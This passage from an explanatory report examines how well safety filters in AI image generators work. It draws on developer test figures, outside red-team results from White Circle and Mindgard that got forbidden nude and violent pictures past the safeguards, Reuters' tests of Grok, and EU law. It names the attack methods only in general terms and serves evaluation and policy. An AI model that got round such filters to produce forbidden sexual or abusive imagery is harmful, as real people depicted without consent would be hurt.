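| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

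For sexual prompts, the service depends almost entirely on blocking, since only about one in ten led to a safe picture. Most prompts about wrongdoing led to a safe picture, but the filters let through more than a fifth of the rest. Filters that other researchers tested also did best on sexual content. The last column may overstate how well the filters work, because some blocked prompts might have produced a harmless picture.

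Many of these percentages come from very few harmful pictures. The figures for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, from which Sunburst produced one harmful picture, Flare two and Images 2.0 four. Those for extremism are consistent with 39 prompts, from which Images 2.0 produced one harmful picture and the newer models none. In a test that small, a model could score 0% even if its true rate were several per cent.

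The two cards also give different figures for Images 2.0. In the first test, 0.87% of its pictures were undetected violations, while in the second, it showed harmful pictures for 1.64% of prompts. The test prompts, grading or safeguards may have changed in between, so readers cannot track progress by comparing the cards.

### What the developer's figures leave out

An automated grader decided which pictures counted as violations in the test of Images 2.0. If the grader shares a weakness with the monitor, both will have missed some harmful pictures, and the test will have counted them as safe. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors. A sample graded by people would show how many, but neither card includes one for these tests.

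The prompts were also fixed in advance, whereas an attacker who learns from refusals can search for requests that get past every layer. So although the layers failed almost independently in OpenAI's data, they may not do so under a determined attack. Similarly, the prompt filter added almost no protection to the image filter in the MMA-Diffusion tests.

Neither card reports how often the service refuses harmless requests, although a system with several checks refuses a request if any one of them flags it. Independent errors help a layered system catch harmful pictures, but they also increase its false alarms. If three checks each wrongly stop 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, the system refuses about 3% of harmless requests.

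Even small error rates affect many pictures in a large commercial service. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) reports that people create 4 billion pictures a week with the company's tools. At that volume, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about 40 million wrongly refused pictures a week. If one request in 100,000 were as provocative as those in the test of Images 2.5, Sunburst's rate of 1.09% would let through about 436 harmful pictures a week. The true share of such requests is not public.

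### Tests by security companies

Testing by outsiders can be more demanding than running a fixed list of prompts. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports that in automated tests by the security company White Circle, between 3.3% and 20.7% of attempts on image models from OpenAI and Google produced forbidden nude pictures. Newer models from both companies did worse than their predecessors. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, a Swiss news report, gives about 13% for the original tests as a whole, while EURweb gives 13.3% for a single older model. According to Watson, neither company initially responded to questions about the results, and neither report mentions a fix.

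An attempt counted as successful if at least one of its three pictures broke the nudity rules. The highest success rate was 20.7% per attempt, which would correspond to about 7.4% per picture if the three pictures were independent. Counting by attempt makes the figures look worse than OpenAI's.

The counting rule does not explain why the two tests disagree about the direction of change. OpenAI found no significant difference between its newer models and Images 2.0, and its count of harmful sexual pictures was slightly lower for the newer ones. White Circle found the newer model it tested easier to defeat. Both results can be correct, because a newer system may handle a fixed set of prompts as well as an older one and still have more weaknesses for a search to find. White Circle did not establish the cause. It uses the results to argue for mandatory testing by independent bodies, which seems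 reasonable given how much a developer's own test can differ from an outside one.

Another security company, Mindgard, reported in June 2026 that it had got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and violent pictures that OpenAI's rules forbid. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the BBC's, OpenAI responded by adding more safeguards against that type of request. Mindgard then found other ways around the restrictions.

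OpenAI runs the safeguards on its own servers, so it could change them for every user at once. But it made this change after outsiders had reported the problem. The change blocked one type of request but did not remove the underlying ability.

### Grok

People misused Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, largely without sophisticated attacks. In January 2026, when X users were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, Reuters tested how it responded to such requests. Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second, while rival chatbots declined.

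The rate fell from 82% to 67% between the two rounds, but with so few requests the fall could be due to chance, so the tests are weak evidence that Grok had become safer. They are much stronger evidence of a difference between companies. The rivals' refusals show that the technology to recognise these requests in a commercial service existed at the time.

Grok's rates are also far above the 3.3% to 20.7% that White Circle reached with attacks designed to defeat safeguards. The tests used different image requests and counted successes differently, but the contrast supports treating Grok mainly as a case of missing or weak safeguards. Policy explains part of the difference. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) describes Grok as the only mainstream image generator with a mode that permits suggestive content that others block by default. Because a filter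 cannot prevent what its operator has decided to allow, a high success rate in such a test does not show that filters of this kind are ineffective.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, companies will no longer make some of these decisions themselves. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU's rules on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

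In the first half of 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, found 6,310 AI-generated images that qualified as child sexual abuse material under British law, according to Watson. That was about 40% more than in the whole of 2025. The foundation wants developers to build safeguards into their generators and to test new models thoroughly for this kind of misuse before release.

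The count covers AI-generated images in general, so it does not measure how well commercial services block such requests. Testing before release could help with both commercial and open models, but filters and account suspensions help only when a company runs the model.
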